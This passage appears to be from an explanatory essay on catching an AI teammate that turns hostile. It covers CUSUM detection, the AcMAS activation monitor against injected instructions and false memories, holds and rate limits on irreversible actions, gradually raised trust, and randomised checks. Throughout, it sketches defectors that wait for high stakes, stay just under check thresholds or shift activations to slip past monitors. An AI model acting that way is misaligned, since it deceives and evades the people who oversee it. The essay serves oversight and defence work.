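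A team with more than the minimum number of observers can detect a change faster than by counting alarms. Fellouris and colleagues study a rule that drops the $M$ highest CUSUM values and raises the alarm when the sum of the rest reaches a threshold. A dishonest observer who exaggerates will probably have its value dropped, and one who reports nothing can only add zero to the sum, because CUSUM never goes negative. With seven observers, two of them dishonest and five who see the change, this rule's delay is about a third of the third-alarm rule's when false alarms are very rare. With only five observers, the minimum needed to tolerate two dishonest ones, the third-alarm rule is better.

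These results hold even against an adversary who knows when the change happens and sees everything the honest observers see. Their weak point is that the team has to choose $M$ in advance. If the observers are copies of one language model, a message that corrupts one may corrupt them all. Using different kinds of observers that don't read one another's reports makes a small $M$ more plausible.

### Evidence from inside the model

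A behavioural detector can't detect an agent that has adopted a hostile objective but still acts loyally. However, the agent's internal activity may differ from a loyal agent's. *When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tests AcMAS, a detector that uses the activations of language-model agents, which are the numbers a network computes as it processes text.

For each response, AcMAS takes the final-layer activations at the last token and scales them to unit length. It averages these vectors across normal runs to build a prototype, then flags any response whose vector differs too much in direction from the prototype. Building the prototype requires no examples of attacks, although the researchers used some to tune the threshold. AcMAS reached nearly its full accuracy with about 50 normal runs.

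The tests used hidden instructions, manipulated tool results and false memories. AcMAS detected 92% to 95% of compromised agents and wrongly flagged 4% to 7% of normal ones. The best competing method, which analysed the pattern of messages between agents, wrongly flagged 20% to 26% when agents worked in synchronised rounds and about half when they didn't.

Even a 5% false-positive rate is too high for a one-strike rule. If it applied independently to each response, a loyal agent would collect about ten flags in a 200-step task. But a CUSUM of the flags would need only four or five responses to detect the switch at $\gamma = 20{,}000$. With 5% of loyal and 94% of hostile responses flagged, each hostile response provides about 2.6 nats of evidence on average, more than eight times as much as an action in the running example.

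A much weaker internal signal could still help with a defector that waits. Suppose a teammate turns hostile at step 60 and does nothing unusual until it acts harmfully at step 180, but its hidden objective raises the internal monitor's flag rate from 5% to 15%. A CUSUM tuned to that difference would detect the change about 84 steps after it happens on average, around step 144.

These tests don't show whether a hidden objective leaves such a signal. Xu and colleagues put misleading material into the agents' inputs, and the last token's activations depend on everything the agent has read, so AcMAS may have detected the material instead of a change of objective. An agent that turns hostile without reading anything unusual could be harder to detect. Xu and colleagues also leave open the problem of an attacker that shifts the activations gradually, and their method works only for agents whose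 internals the observer can access.

While these questions remain open, internal evidence is probably not yet reliable enough to be the main defence against defection. It is better used to supplement behavioural evidence than to justify relaxing other protections.

AcMAS can also respond to a flagged agent without removing it, by pushing its activations back towards the normal prototype and having it answer again. This cut the success rate of attacks from 85–91% to 2–5%, and 98% of tasks still produced an output, compared with 83% when the best competing method isolated suspects. False alarms do less harm when the response is milder, so the observer can use a lower threshold.

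### A hold on irreversible actions

A team can also lengthen the detection window by delaying potentially harmful actions. Suppose a three-step act in the running example ends with a request to delete the only copy of some records. If the team holds every such deletion for 10 steps, and an alarm during that time cancels it, the window grows from 3 steps to 13.

If the defector keeps deviating on 40% of its steps during the hold, the upper limit on timely detection rises from 1% to 36%, for the same 1% risk of a false alarm over the task. Real detectors gain less:

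| Detector | Caught without the hold | Caught with a 10-step hold |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM with a threshold of 8.4, starting from zero | 0% | 13% |
| Alarm at 7 unexpected actions in the last 13 | about 0.1% | at least 23% |

Both detectors keep the risk of a false alarm at about 1% or less.

A defector that knows about the hold can return to ordinary work after making the request, and the chance of an alarm then hardly changes. A person who takes 10 steps to react to an alarm would also use up the whole hold.

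The hold is more useful if someone uses it to examine the request itself. Suppose a reviewer recognises 80% of harmful deletions and wrongly blocks 2% of honest ones. The team then stops 80% of harmful deletions, however normal the rest of the defector's record looks. If a loyal task includes five deletions, the reviewer has about a 10% chance of blocking at least one. That error rate is high, but a blocked deletion usually does less damage than a false accusation. If no other work can continue during a hold, the holds for the five deletions also take up 50 steps, a quarter of the task.

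A review protects only against actions that the team has thought to hold for approval. The team might miss the publishing of a password, for example, because it can look like an ordinary file upload. The reviewer also has to be independent of the teammate, since an AI reviewer that would defect under the same conditions could approve the request.

Rate limits also lengthen the window, by making the harm take more steps. A defector that can transfer all of a team's money in one step has at most a 0.02% chance of triggering a timely alarm if its transfer looks like ordinary work. If the team allows only a fiftieth of the money to leave per step, the theft takes 50 steps. If the defector deviates as in the running example throughout the theft, CUSUM stops it after about 24 steps on average, with roughly half of the money still there. The same limit would slow down any honest transfer of that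 size.

### Starting small

A team can start a new teammate on small jobs, rather than giving it full access, and raise the stakes as the teammate's record grows. *Starting Small in Project Choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) models how fast the stakes can rise. Before each job, a principal chooses a level of trust, $\alpha$, between 0 and 1. If the agent cooperates, both gain $\alpha$. If the agent betrays the principal, the agent gains $\alpha x$, the principal loses $\alpha c$, and the relationship ends. The principal doesn't know $x$, the agent's gain from betrayal at full trust.

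Let $\delta$ be how much a gain on the next job is worth compared with one now. Cooperating forever at full trust is worth $1/(1-\delta)$, so an agent with a larger $x$ will betray sooner or later. If it betrays on job $k$, it gains $\alpha_k x$. If it waits for one more job, it gains $\alpha_k + \delta\alpha_{k+1}x$. It therefore prefers to betray now rather than on the next job only if

$$\frac{\alpha_{k+1}}{\alpha_k} \le \frac{1 - 1/x}{\delta}.$$

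With $\delta = 0.9$ and $x = 20$, the team can raise the stakes by at most 5.6% per job. If it raised them faster, the agent would wait and betray when more was at stake. Starting from 1% of full trust, the team would need about 85 jobs to reach full trust, but a betrayal on the first job would do only 1% of the damage it would do at full trust.

Hua and Watson show that a principal can build lasting cooperation with good agents by starting with small stakes and raising them over time, no matter how common bad agents are. Joel Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment* reaches a similar conclusion for two partners who are each unsure of the other. In its most efficient equilibria, good and bad types separate quickly. In *Gradualism in a Principal Agent Interaction* (2021), a laboratory experiment, principals earned more when the stakes started small than when they stayed the same throughout.

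Stakes can also be weighted too heavily towards the end. In *Building rational cooperation on their own*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson had pairs of people play a game twice, with the total stakes fixed. Each time, players chose whether to keep some tokens or give their partner three times as many. Joint earnings were highest when between 60% and 70% of the stakes were in the second round, and players who could choose the split moved towards that range. Putting still more into the second round made betrayal there more tempting. It also made first-round cooperation less informative, because even players who planned to betray had more reason to cooperate at first.

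The same problem is worse with a patient defector. In Hua and Watson's model, an agent that values future gains as much as present ones ($\delta = 1$) waits to defect however slowly the stakes rise. Starting with low stakes exposes only agents that are impatient or expect to lose their access before they can use it.

The models also assume that an agent's motives are fixed from the start. If a teammate is loyal for 85 jobs and adopts a hostile objective on the 86th, probation couldn't have revealed the motive because it didn't exist yet. A permanent limit on access is safer against such a teammate than one that expires after good behaviour.

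### Lower thresholds for higher stakes

No team can keep every job small. When a teammate is about to take an action that could do great harm, the observer can require less evidence before stepping in. Suppose a check costs $C$ and always prevents a harm of $H$ if the teammate is hostile and about to strike. If the probability of hostility is $p$, the check is worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{C}{H}.$$

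The two-threshold controller also sets its thresholds to minimise cost, without a fixed limit on false alarms. The table applies the formula to an observer that uses Shiryaev's posterior with $\rho = 0.001$ and has seen a long run of expected actions.

| Possible harm, compared with the cost of a check | Belief needed for a check | Unexpected actions in a row that justify one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 50% | 5 |
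| 10 times | 10% | 3 |
| 100 times | 1% | 1 |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | none |

In the last row, the observer should check the action even if the teammate's record is spotless. With this $\rho$, the observer's belief that the teammate is hostile before the next action never falls much below 0.3%, so checking is always worthwhile when the action's potential harm is more than about 330 times the burden of a check.

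A constant $\rho$ probably understates the danger at these moments, because a defector that plans ahead will wait until the stakes are high to switch. If the observer thinks there is a 5% chance that a teammate would turn hostile when given access to the payment system, it should check any action there that could do more than 20 times as much harm as the check itself. Honest teammates who do important work will then face more checks than others, even though they have done nothing suspicious.

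A defector that knows the thresholds for automatic checks can keep its harmful actions just below them. The observer can make this riskier by also checking a random share of the smaller actions. If it checks one in five, a defector that needs ten such actions to do serious harm has about an 11% chance of completing them all unchecked.
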